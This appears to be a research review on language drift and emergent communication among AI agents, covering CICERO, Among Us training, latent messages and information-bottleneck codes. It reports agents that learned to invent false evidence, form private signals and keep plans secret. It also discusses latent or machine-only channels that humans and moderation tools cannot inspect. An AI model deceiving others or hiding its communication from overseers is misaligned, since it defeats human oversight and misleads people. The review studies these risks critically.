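A word's meaning can change more easily if the word is used for only one purpose. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) therefore trained one listener with several speakers, each with a different task.

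They first analysed a game with two commands, "push red" and "push blue". Let p be the probability that the speaker gives the command for the correct button, and q the probability that the listener does what the command says. The expected reward is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The agents can earn full reward with p = q = 1, where both agents use the words normally, or with p = q = 0, where the speaker always names the wrong button and the listener always presses the other one. Jacob and colleagues proved that training leads to the reversed code whenever p + q starts below 1. This can happen even if the listener starts with roughly the right meanings. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, for example, the speaker is wrong so often that the listener learns to disobey before the speaker learns to give the right command.

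Now suppose the same listener also plays a second game in which the correct buttons are reversed. The second game's speaker starts with the same habits as the first, so it gives the right command 70% of the time. At first, one speaker teaches the listener to disobey and the other teaches it to obey, and the two effects are equally strong, so they cancel. Meanwhile, because the listener obeys more often than not, both speakers learn to name the correct button for their own game. From then on, the listener does better by obeying in both games. Jacob and colleagues proved that the normal meanings always survive in this setting if the listener starts out obeying more than half the time and both speakers start with the same habits.

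They tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the speaker picks one of 500 commands written by people and the listener controls an army. Both agents first learned from about 76,000 human commands and the actions that followed them. The agents then trained to win under either one set of rules or three sets that differed in how strong each kind of unit was. With three sets, each had its own speaker, but all shared one listener.

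| Speaker | Wins, listener trained on one set of rules | Wins, listener trained on three |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with this listener | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Trained only to imitate people | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| Trained under other rules (three tests) | 57.5–74.8% | 72.9–88.3% |

The second row is the best evidence about drift, because a speaker that only imitates people uses commands the way people do. The listener with three sets of rules had practised on more games in total, but this doesn't explain its advantage. The other listener still won slightly less often with the imitating speaker (59.2%) when it got three times as many games.

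Jacob and colleagues also calculated the probability that a listener told to build one kind of unit would build a different one, and summed this over all the kinds of unit. The total was 2.98 for the listener trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the one trained on several, so training on several tasks reduced drift but left a lot of it. "Swordman" was especially likely to come to mean "spearman". Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so a listener that misunderstood the command won more often. A second task protects a word only if misunderstanding it makes the listener do worse, so a second game where spearmen are also stronger would not protect "swordman".

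### Periodic resets

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, pulls the model's weights back towards their starting point. As the speaker trains for reward, the program also keeps a running average of its weights, updated at each step by

average ← a · average + (1 − a) · current weights

where a is slightly below 1. The average begins at the original model and moves more slowly than the speaker. At regular intervals, the program replaces the speaker's weights with the average, then sets the average back to the original model. The speaker loses some of what it has learned but recovers quickly, because the average retains part of its progress.

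This method gave higher reward with less drift than other methods in the same number of steps. It achieved the best results of its time in a small game of translating through an intermediate language and beat all the alternatives in a film-review sentiment task. It also improved the performance and alignment of a question-answering chatbot with seven billion parameters. The method requires no new human data, but it doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, because both move the model away from its original weights. The designer still has to choose how often to reset.

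### Drift in current language models

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues wrote in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* that researchers had almost entirely abandoned training whole dialogue systems through interaction, partly because of language drift. This kind of training has since returned with LLMs, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning is now used to train teams of LLM agents together on shared tasks. If the agents are rewarded only for team success, their messages can again drift.

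The evidence is clearer for single models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text resembles a message a model sends itself, and reward for a correct answer doesn't directly affect its wording. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* compared two ways of training small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and having the models imitate reasoning written out for them. Other language models then read part of a trained model's reasoning, without the problem, and tried to guess the answer it would give.

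For Llama and Gemma, the readers did worse with the reward-trained reasoning, while for Qwen they did about equally well with both kinds. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, but the other two had to acquire new skills. For both Llama and Gemma, separate reward-trained runs of the same model were also worse at reading each other's reasoning than runs trained by imitation, so each run had apparently drifted in its own direction. If this carries over to teams, agents will be most likely to drift on tasks they can't yet do. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and all learned from the same set of problems.

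*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* also proves that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. But the paper's measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that becomes certain of the right answer drifts by this measure even if its reasoning stays in perfect English. The proof also doesn't show how much reward is lost under a given limit, and the paper did not test this in an experiment. In the translation game, keeping the messages close to English raised the final score. But the RLVR paper cites a case where limiting drift hurt performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, performed worse when a penalty made its text more readable.

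*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists three remedies for drift in LLM agents: a divergence penalty, freezing some of the model's layers, and low-rank adaptation. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the addition might consist of two tables of 4,096 × 8, which together contain 0.4% as many numbers. Training only this addition limits how much the model can change, but a small change may be enough to swap the meanings of two words.

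Designers often combine these remedies, as in the training of the Molmo speaker that described objects for people. Another option is to freeze the communicating agents, so that they can't learn a private code from reward. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* does this and trains a separate agent to intervene when they stray from their goal, though its purpose isn't to prevent language drift.

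### Warning signs

Drift is easiest to catch if the designer sets aside a few hundred situations before training, has each saved version of the speaker describe them, and tracks several scores for the descriptions, since no single score detects every kind of drift.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Messages get longer or repeat words | The speaker gains nothing by stopping | Limit the length, and also add a KL penalty, because a limit only slows drift |
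| Task score rises while the messages' probability per word under a frozen language model falls | Loss of grammar | Raise β or reset more often |
| Messages stay fluent but match human captions or pictures less well | Loss of meaning | Add human examples or an image reward, since more reward for fluency won't help |
| A word appears where people would use a different one | A swap such as "punk" for "child" | Add examples and tasks in which the difference between the two words matters |
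| Success rises with the training partner but falls with a fixed listener | A code shared by the pair | Freeze the partner, or train with several partners or tasks |
| Other scores hold steady but people understand less | Private meanings attached to true sentences | Get the reward from a fixed listener, or switch to reranking |
| Neither the messages nor the task score change | A penalty that is too strong | Lower β |

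In every case but the last, the designer should first return both agents to the most recent saved version that passed the checks. Otherwise, a listener that has learned the private code may misunderstand normal English, and the speaker would then lose reward for correcting its language.

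## Using large language models as the channel between agents

Agents that contain an LLM can write and read ordinary English while they work, so nobody has to ground or translate an invented code. In RoCo, for example, each robot arm has its own LLM, and the arms plan their paths in dialogue. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) describe RoCo in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, a review of ways to combine LLMs with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

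A fluent English message can still fail in several ways. Suppose an agent sends "I'll search room 3". The message doesn't match the state of the task if the building has no room 3, and it doesn't match the agent's actions if the agent then goes to room 5. Its teammate may also misread the message as a request to meet in room 3.

### CICERO: planning first, then writing

The best-known early attempt to deal with all of them is CICERO, an agent for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private pairs before each turn, and then carry out their orders at the same time, with no obligation to keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta described CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Its language model has only 2.7 billion parameters, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design clearly separates choosing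 what to do from choosing how to say it.

The researchers trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games between people. During play, CICERO works as follows:

1. A model that imitates people predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner shifts these predictions towards orders that benefit the player who gives them, then chooses CICERO's own orders.
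3. The planner passes an "intent" to the language model. This consists of the orders CICERO plans to give and the orders it would like from the recipient, chosen from those the recipient is likely to accept.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt CICERO's position.
6. CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest orders.

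To learn step 4, the language model needed an intent for every human message in its training data. The orders people gave were poor labels because people lie and change their minds, so the researchers trained a separate model on conversations that seemed truthful. It predicted what the two players would do if they agreed to the message's proposal and said nothing more. On a small test set, these labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

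The planner uses the same idea as the KL penalty, but applies it to moves instead of words. It assumes that each player wants a high expected score without departing too far from how people play:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Here τ(a) is the probability of move a under the imitation model, Q(a) is the move's expected value, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people in a certain position hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 40% with λ = 0.1 and to about 88% with λ = 0.03. The value of a move depends on what the other players do, so the planner repeats the calculation for the players involved and averages the results.

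Messages affect the plan through τ. In one example, CICERO played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, CICERO predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and it withdrew its own fleet. When England's reply was hostile, CICERO predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences in place.

### How well CICERO's messages matched its plans

Experts rated messages that different versions of the language model wrote for 126 game situations, before any filtering.

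| Input to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board or intent | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Board added | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Board and intent added | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Perplexity improved by only 4% from the first row to the last, while the share of messages that fitted the board rose by 25 percentage points. Measuring only how human-like the text is would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Even the full model contradicted the board in about one in eight messages.

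The filters reduced such errors but did not remove them. One group of classifiers detected 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter, which looked for messages that made the intended moves less likely, caught 65% of the faulty ones but discarded 24% of all messages.

CICERO normally told its partner the move it was currently planning. But because it replanned after every message, a promise that was honest when sent could be false by the end of the turn. Honesty could also hurt its play, since a truthful agent might warn a neighbour of an attack. The last filter estimated how each message would change the other players' plans and removed messages that lowered the value of CICERO's intended move. CICERO could therefore keep an attack secret without lying about it.

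Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league, where it played against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

During the games, the other players did not know that one of them was an AI, and none of their messages showed that anyone had noticed. This is good evidence that people could negotiate with CICERO, though the researchers acknowledge that the five-minute negotiation periods helped to hide its mistakes. The league results also don't show how many of CICERO's points came from its messages, because it always played with both its planner and its language model.

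### Rewarding messages that change listeners' beliefs

CICERO needed a large archive of human conversations about its task. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained agents to discuss a task without such an archive. They used a text version of the game Among Us, in which four "crewmates" do chores in a small grid of rooms while one "imposter" tries to kill them. Players can see only the room they are in. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their chores.

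A single language model with 1.5 billion parameters controlled each player's movements, messages and votes. Winning or losing reveals very little about whether a particular sentence was useful, so the researchers added two training signals.

The first teaches listening. After every message, the program asks each crewmate who the imposter is, and training minimizes

L_listen = − log π(q | h)

where q is the true imposter and h is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. The second teaches speaking. It adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter, and rewards the speaker for the change caused by its message:

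r = B_after − B_before, where B = Σₖ πₖ(q | hₖ)

Suppose three crewmates put the probability that the true imposter is guilty at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. After a teammate says "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", which is the room with the body, the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Their sum has gone from 1.1 to 1.9, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.8. Imposters train on the negative of this reward and learn to shift the blame.

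The model won less than 20% of games before training, and so did a version with seven billion parameters. Crewmates trained with both signals won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of this improvement came from the listening signal rather than the speaking reward. Apparently a pretrained model already produces useful messages, and much of the difficulty is getting its teammates to draw the right conclusion from them. When the imposters also kept learning, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

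The speaking reward is seriously flawed because it depends on what listeners come to believe, not on whether the message is true. If a crewmate invents evidence against the real imposter and the others believe it, the crewmate earns the full reward. Sarkar and colleagues found that the trained crewmates often did this. They call the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as a goal for future work. In a simulator, a program could check at least some claims against the record of where everyone was and penalize false ones.

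When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking. Only the imposter then spoke, and everyone voted against the speaker. Silence had become a private signal for "crewmate", and with it the team won nearly every game against an imposter that had not adapted. The researchers prevented this by including one frozen crewmate that had learned to listen but never trained on the game's rewards. Like the fixed listener in the picture games, it makes private conventions less rewarding for the team because it doesn't share them. The researchers also had to tune a KL penalty, because the reward-trained models otherwise drifted into random tokens. The study tested only teams of models, so it doesn't show whether people would understand the discussions or be misled by them.

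### Designs that use the LLM before play

Because LLMs can be too slow to run during play, some designs use them only in preparation, as LangGround does.

LLM-guided communication also uses an LLM only before the agents start to train. The LLM writes the code that produces the messages, then revises it twice. Before each revision, it gets a report on how well a separate network can estimate the game's state with and without the messages. An estimate counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold. The first report gives each agent's success rate, and the second gives the variance between agents. For example, if only five of ten agents can locate the enemy, the variance is 0.25, and it falls to zero when all ten can.

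Bae and colleagues also tested the method on StarCraft II battles with armies that change every time. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over five training runs.

| Communication | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Every agent shares all its observations | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Code written by an LLM | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

Sharing everything was far worse than sharing nothing, presumably because the agents had to learn what to ignore. The choice of LLM mattered much less. In an earlier set of battles, code from five LLMs produced average win rates of 79.8% to 82.9%. The method directly tests whether messages match the state of the game but has no comparable test of whether they match what the sender does next.

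*LangMARL*, by Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), trains a team of LLM agents by rewriting their instructions, leaving the weights of all the LLMs unchanged. After several episodes, another LLM reads the full record and explains how each agent helped or hurt the team. Further LLM calls turn these comments into suggested changes, combine the suggestions and rewrite each agent's instructions. Each agent then acts on its own instructions in the next round.

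After five such rounds, LangMARL had the highest average score in every test. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, it earned 184.4 points, compared with 163.8 for the best alternative. On questions that required combining several facts, it led by only 60.2% to 59.1%. Scores in Overcooked fell when the agents received one shared evaluation instead of individual comments.

In LangMARL, much of the English is feedback from the training process to the agents, and in the games the agents mostly coordinate through their actions. An engineer can read the instructions, but an LLM may not follow them exactly. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt similarly point out that a readable message may not explain what caused the agent's action.

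| Design | LLM during training | LLM during play | What teammates receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | Learns from human games | Writes messages that fit the planner's intent | English |
| Among Us agents | Learns from reward | Moves, writes, reads and votes | English |
| LLM-guided communication | Writes and revises code before the agents train | Does not run | Numbers with defined meanings |
| LangMARL | Evaluates agents and rewrites their instructions | Acts | Actions, or text in language tasks |

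### Latent messages

An LLM writes a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiving LLM must then process the text. Latent messages skip both steps by sending vectors from inside the sender. *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 such methods published up to July 2026, distinguishes them mainly by what they send.

Some methods send hidden states, also called activations, which are the vectors that each layer of an LLM produces for every token. They contain the results of the model's computation so far. *Interlat*, the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), collects vectors from the sender's last layer and passes them through a small trained adapter. The receiver gets the adapter's output between two markers, where a text message would normally go.

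Other methods send a key-value (KV) cache, which stores the results of each layer's calculations on earlier text so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it for every new word. LatentMAS puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's, so the receiver continues as if it had already processed everything the sender had.

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) tested one of the simplest methods, which needs only a single vector and no training. In one game, model A receives the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and model B has to name the country she is in.

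1. Model A processes its sentence up to layer 26 and stops without writing anything.
2. Model B processes its question up to layer 26.
3. The program takes A's vector for the last token and puts it in place of B's vector for the last token.
4. Model B continues through its remaining layers and writes the answer.

The researchers also tried adding or averaging the two vectors, but replacement worked best, possibly because a sum or an average can fall outside the range of vectors that B normally processes. Model B can do without its own last vector because it still has the vectors for the rest of the question. The table compares the method with English messages in this game and in another about choosing an investment. Both agents were copies of the same Llama model.

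| Game and model size | No message | English | Activation | One model with both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 3 billion | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Countries, 8 billion | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Investment, 3 billion | 38.6% | 74.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Investment, 8 billion | 54.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

Activations beat English in all four comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than the published confidence intervals make it look. The intervals are less than one point wide, which is too narrow for 100 questions in the country game and 70 in the investment game. If we treat the questions as independent trials, the gains are 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors in the country game and 2.5 and 2.1 in the investment game.

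Sending activations from a 3-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one beat two rounds of English debate on five of seven knowledge and reasoning tests and tied on one. The largest relative gain was 27%, in formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. On school mathematics, debate scored 75% and activations 64%. These problems take several steps to solve, and both models can write out the steps in a debate, but the model sending activations writes none.

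### How much computation latent messages save

Ramesh and Li report that their method needed less than a quarter of the computation that communicating in English did. In their formula, however, each model reprocesses its whole input for every new token, which a KV cache makes unnecessary.

Suppose the two prompts, the message and the answer each have 100 tokens. With caching, the sender of an English message processes 200 tokens and the receiver 300, for a total of 500. If the sender passes activations instead, it processes 100 tokens through most of its layers and the receiver processes 200. The total is just under 300, a saving of about 40%. Longer messages would increase the saving, and the time saved could be greater than the computation saved because the sender no longer writes tokens one after another.

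A KV cache is much larger than a single vector. *Beyond tokens* notes that the extra data can make communication slower overall if the agents run on different machines with a slow connection.

### Whether the receiver uses the content

In their audit, Zhang and Emu swapped latent messages between problems and showed that a higher score doesn't prove the receiver learned anything from a message. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) is a larger audit that separates tasks the receiver can solve alone from tasks it can't.

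For the second kind, they gave the sender four made-up facts, such as which invented word went with each of four invented names. The receiver saw only a multiple-choice question about them. With LatentMAS and the model Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's facts were irrelevant to the question, accuracy was 23–25%, as expected from guessing. The receiver was clearly using the cache's content, because when it got the cache meant for a different question, it gave the answer that fitted the wrong cache about 64% of the time.

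On ordinary tests of school mathematics and science, the cache's content made almost no difference. For three sizes of Qwen3, Cheng and colleagues found that the right cache and one from another question gave results within 2.8 points of each other. They chose this limit because LatentMAS had reported an average gain of 2.8% over text. Zhang and Emu found a gain of 5.2 points on the same mathematics test, but they used only 100 problems. Cheng and colleagues had 2,500 answers per condition, so their result deserves more weight, although the two audits may not have used exactly the same version of the method.

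On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Testing only with zeros would therefore have been misleading.

The receiver also answered every question about the made-up facts correctly when Cheng and colleagues put the facts directly in its prompt in English. The prompt held an exact copy of the facts, not a message written by the sender, so this is not a fair comparison of the two channels. It does show that English is enough for such a task, so the task gives no reason to give up a readable log.

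### What readers and new partners lose

A person who inspects a latent message sees only numbers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that one benefit of a shared language is that bystanders can read it, and that agents lose this benefit when they exchange caches. *LatBridge* (2026), a paper about replacing models in teams that communicate this way, notes that text-only moderation tools may also have difficulty inspecting latent messages. The vectors may still encode details about the task or the user that a program could recover, so they do not protect private information.

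Agents paired for the first time may be unable to use each other's vectors, because a vector that represents "Greece" in one model may represent nothing in another. Many methods avoid this problem by using copies of the same model. Ramesh and Li instead sent activations between different model families without converting them, with mixed results. When a small Gemma model received activations from a small Qwen model, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 45% to 55%, but the accuracy of its biographies fell from 83% to 73%.

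A trained converter can help, but not reliably. Ramesh and Li fitted one to 3,072 ordinary sentences. It raised accuracy on professional law questions from 30% to 45% and lowered it on psychology questions from 85% to 70%. In the test with made-up facts, Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts through the released converter for the Cache-to-Cache method.

Even agents with a working latent channel may need a new one for each task. The latent channels in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* did not detectably help on different tasks without further training. LLMs that communicate in English need no converter, and a person can join them. Latent messages are therefore a poor fit for ad hoc teamwork, where nobody knows in advance which model, if any, the partner will run on.

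Agents can also switch between the two kinds of communication. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two agents detected that they were both machines and switched to a sound-based protocol, which a human listener could not follow.

### Turning latent messages back into text

Attempts to read latent messages are still limited. Ramesh and Li proposed translating activations by the beliefs they create in a listener, as Andreas and colleagues had done for smaller networks, but did not try it. In their audit, Zhang and Emu tested whether a program could determine from a latent message if the sender's own answer was correct. The test checks for one fact chosen in advance and doesn't translate the message into a sentence.

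Another approach is to ask the receiver a question that it can answer only from the message. Cheng and colleagues did this with made-up facts to test the channel, and an investigator could also do it to find out what a particular message contained. The method works only for facts the investigator thinks to ask about, and the receiver may guess or combine the message with its own knowledge. The investigator could ask the same questions with a message from a different task to see how often that happens.

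The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model's internal vectors in full sentences. Applying them to messages between agents would be a natural next step, but they tend to add false details and would do so in descriptions of these messages too.

*Beyond tokens* suggests sending a short English statement alongside the vectors, with a cryptographic link between the two. The link can prove that nobody altered either part in transit, but not that the English covers everything the receiver learns from the vectors. A designer can test the coverage by keeping the English the same and replacing the vectors with those from another task. If the receiver's decisions change, a person who reads only the English is missing part of what affects those decisions.

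## What readable messages cost and how to choose a method

Requiring agents to use human language can lower their reward, slow down their messages or take a lot of human data. In LangGround and LAMARL, however, this requirement helped the agents learn. The effect a designer should expect depends on what the messages have to do besides helping the agents earn reward.

### Utility, informativeness and complexity

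Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, trained agents to maximize

λ_U · E[ U(x, y) ] − λ_I · E[ KL(m_x ‖ m̂_c) ] − λ_C · I(x; c)

Here x is what the speaker observes, c is the speaker's message, and y is the listener's action. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

Utility, U, is the task reward. Informativeness is how well a listener can infer from the message what the speaker observed, regardless of the task. The formula measures a lack of informativeness as the divergence between the speaker's belief m_x about the situation and the belief m̂_c that a listener forms from the message, and penalizes it. Complexity is the mutual information between observations and messages, roughly the number of bits a message carries about what the speaker sees.

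Some papers use these words differently. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* uses "informativeness" to mean the listener's success in the task, which counts as utility in this report.

A code can have high utility and low informativeness. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver about the angle of the steering wheel. Suppose all angles are equally likely and the car goes roughly straight if the wheel is within 18° of the centre, which covers a tenth of the circle. A listener who has to guess the angle picks the middle of the range the word describes.

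| Code | Does it show whether the car is going straight? | Average error in guessing the angle | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Straight" or "veering" | Always | 74° | 0.47 bits |
| "Left" or "right" | Never | 45° | 1 bit |

The "straight" code is perfect for its own task, but it is little use to anyone who needs to know which way the car is turning. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* shows that agents can play a picture-picking game optimally even when the pictures that share a message have nothing in common.

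Relabelling the messages changes neither the reward nor the full objective. The full objective can make a code resemble human language in its level of detail, but people still have to supply the words.

### How VQ-VIB works

Tucker and colleagues trained their agents with a method called vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB). It develops the idea of tokens that have neighbours, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2021.

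1. The speaker's network turns an observation into the centre and spread of a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the program draws one point z from the cloud.
2. The program replaces z with the nearest vector in a codebook, a list of K vectors whose positions change during training. That vector is the message.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the observation from the message, and the listener uses the message to choose an action.
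4. Training raises the reward, lowers the squared error of the reconstruction, and penalizes each cloud for differing from a standard cloud that is the same for all observations.

If every observation produced the standard cloud, the messages would reveal nothing. The penalty is therefore an upper limit on complexity. As λ_C rises, the clouds overlap more and the agents stop using some of their vectors, although K stays the same. Other researchers limit complexity by giving agents only k symbols, which allows at most log₂ k bits, but this requires choosing the vocabulary size in advance.

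In one test, the speaker saw a target location and sent a single message, and the listener had to go there. A higher λ_I led to faster learning and higher reward with every type of speaker, without any human data. Raising λ_C then led the speaker to divide the map into larger regions, and the reward fell. Simpler codes can therefore reduce reward even when the agents are not required to use English.

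### Colour categories like those of human languages

Tucker and colleagues also had agents describe colours from the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 languages name 330 colour samples. The listener had to pick the target from two colours. The researchers gradually raised λ_C, which made the agents' codes coarser, and compared each language with the code most like it. The average dissimilarity was 0.16 for these agents and 0.42 for agents trained on reward alone.

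Part of this difference arises because the agents with a changing λ_C produced many codes to choose from, while those trained on reward alone produced a narrow range. Like purity, the score depends only on how the codes group colours, not on which symbol stands for which group.

Agents with ordinary one-hot symbols matched the human categories equally well, also at 0.16, when trained on the full objective. VQ-VIB agents earned higher reward at the same complexity, and their messages were arranged more usefully. In Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, the distance between two VQ-VIB messages predicted the distance between their colours with an r² of 0.97, compared with 0.76 for one-hot symbols.

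*CtD* (2026) points out that single colours don't require a compositional language and that the VQ-VIB work did not measure compositionality, so the colour results provide little evidence about sentences.

### Translation into English words

The 2025 study used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 pictures, each with about 36 names from English speakers. Most people might call one picture "bird" while a few call it "duck". The agents were trained on pictures from a fifth of the 442 most common names, then tested on pictures that nobody had given any of those names.

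More pressure to be informative helped agents succeed on these unfamiliar pictures. When the listener had to choose among 32 pictures, agents that combined four tokens in each message succeeded about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as one-hot agents. But their messages were less human-like.

To test translation, Tucker and colleagues fitted a linear map between the agents' messages and GloVe embeddings, which represent English words as vectors. A simulated English speaker used one of the human names for the target, the map converted the name into the agents' code, and the trained listener picked a picture. Success rose as the code became more informative, then levelled off once the code was about as informative as the English names. This makes sense, because being able to tell ducks from geese doesn't help a listener if the speaker only says "bird".

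The researchers also checked whether pictures with similar messages had similar English names. The match was closest when the code was about as informative as English, and got worse when the code was more informative. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar limit in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, where translation improved only until the code was as complex as English.

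A designer who plans to translate a code should therefore aim for about as much detail as people use. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the map required human names for the pictures, the test covered only translation from English to the agents' code, and the human side was a simulation that used single words.

### Why grounding costs reward in some tasks and helps in others

In the 2020 clip-art game, agents with an invented code succeeded 98% of the time with each other, and every speaker that used English did worse with its own partner. But LangGround and LAMARL agents often learned faster than ungrounded ones. This may be because labels help when they contain task knowledge that the agents lack, and reduce reward when they only restrict what the agents may send.

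The clip-art game fits this explanation. A caption describes one scene without indicating which detail distinguishes it from the other. The agents learned to tell the two scenes apart almost perfectly from reward alone, so the captions added little and ruled out codes that worked better. However, some of the loss may have had another cause, because the fine-tuned speakers saw only the target picture.

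In LangGround, the messages from GPT-4 often mention the next move, as in "moving down from (0, 3)", and Li and colleagues believe that the language training also guided the agents' actions. The language loss compares only messages, so it can't directly reward a good move. But each agent's message and action come from the same internal state, and a state that makes it easy to express a sensible plan probably also makes it easy to act on one.

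Toquebiau and colleagues designed the language in LAMARL to describe only what matters for the task, such as where the prey is. The agent can already see everything in these descriptions, but they pick out the relevant parts. This would explain why learning the language helped even agents that never sent a message.

The navigation results from VQ-VIB are harder to explain this way. Those agents had no labels or expert examples, yet they learned faster when training rewarded informative messages. This is probably because the decoder gives feedback on every message, even while the listener is still too unskilled for a good message to earn reward. Some of LangGround's benefit could come from having any extra training signal of this kind.

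Li and colleagues' comparisons partly support that possibility. In the harder pursuit task, ungrounded agents that learned to reconstruct their observations ended up about as good as LangGround agents, but they did worse in the rescue task, where the GPT-4 messages also contained plans and requests. In all five of Toquebiau and colleagues' tasks, agents trained to reconstruct observations did worse than agents that learned descriptions in words. So additional feedback probably explains some of the gain, and the content of the labels probably explains some of the rest.

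Useful content alone is not enough, either. Toquebiau and colleagues' version of LangGround learned from the same descriptions as LAMARL but failed on the task with matching landmarks. In Gupta and colleagues' image game, grounded agents with too few captions did worse than agents using an invented code.

Language training helps when it teaches agents something they would learn slowly from reward, provided there is enough data and the messages can carry it. It lowers reward when the agents can find a code of their own that works better than the target language. Early results are a poor guide to which effect will be larger. On the landmark task, for example, LAMARL learned slowly at first but finished ahead of every other method.

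A simple experiment could test this more directly. One team would train on the real descriptions, and another on the same descriptions with each word consistently replaced by its own nonsense word, which keeps all the task knowledge but makes the descriptions unreadable. If both teams learned equally well, the benefit would come from the information the descriptions pick out, not from their being in English. Training a third team on descriptions from the wrong situations would show how much labels with no useful knowledge hurt learning.

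The outcome should be different for pretrained language models, because they already know English and would have to learn the nonsense words. This fits the French-English-German translation game, where keeping the messages close to English improved the final German translations.

### The efficiency attenuation study

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) is named for the loss of performance it predicts when agents with their own code have to use a human-like one. Zhang presents the result as a challenge to the theory that thinking requires a language-like format.

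Two agents started in fixed corners of a 5×5 grid and had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each saw its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. They lost one point per step and gained ten for success. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols. In one group the agents learned which symbol to send, while in the other a fixed rule chose it based on the treasure's direction from the sender. Over the last 100 of 500 training rounds, teams with learned symbols needed an average of 28.7 steps, compared with 43.2 for teams with the fixed rule.

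The difference is large, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The fixed-rule teams took 50.5% more steps than the teams with learned symbols, so the teams with learned symbols took about 34% fewer. The paper's conclusion instead reports that they took 50.5% fewer.

More importantly, Zhang trained the two groups separately and no agent ever switched codes, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents have to give up a code they developed themselves. It also had no group without messages, so we can't tell whether the learned symbols helped the agents or the fixed symbols hindered them.

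The task doesn't require messages. Both agents can see the treasure, and no cell is more than eight moves from a corner. Two agents that ignored each other, walked to the treasure and waited there would finish in eight steps or fewer, apart from delays caused by the random moves used in training. Both groups took far more steps than that. The study therefore shows how much the agents had learned after 500 rounds, not how well each code works once agents have mastered it.

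Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code, which is impossible as described because a choice among four symbols can have at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Zhang also reports that two of the symbols made up 77% of messages after 300 rounds, which would limit the entropy to about 1.8 bits.

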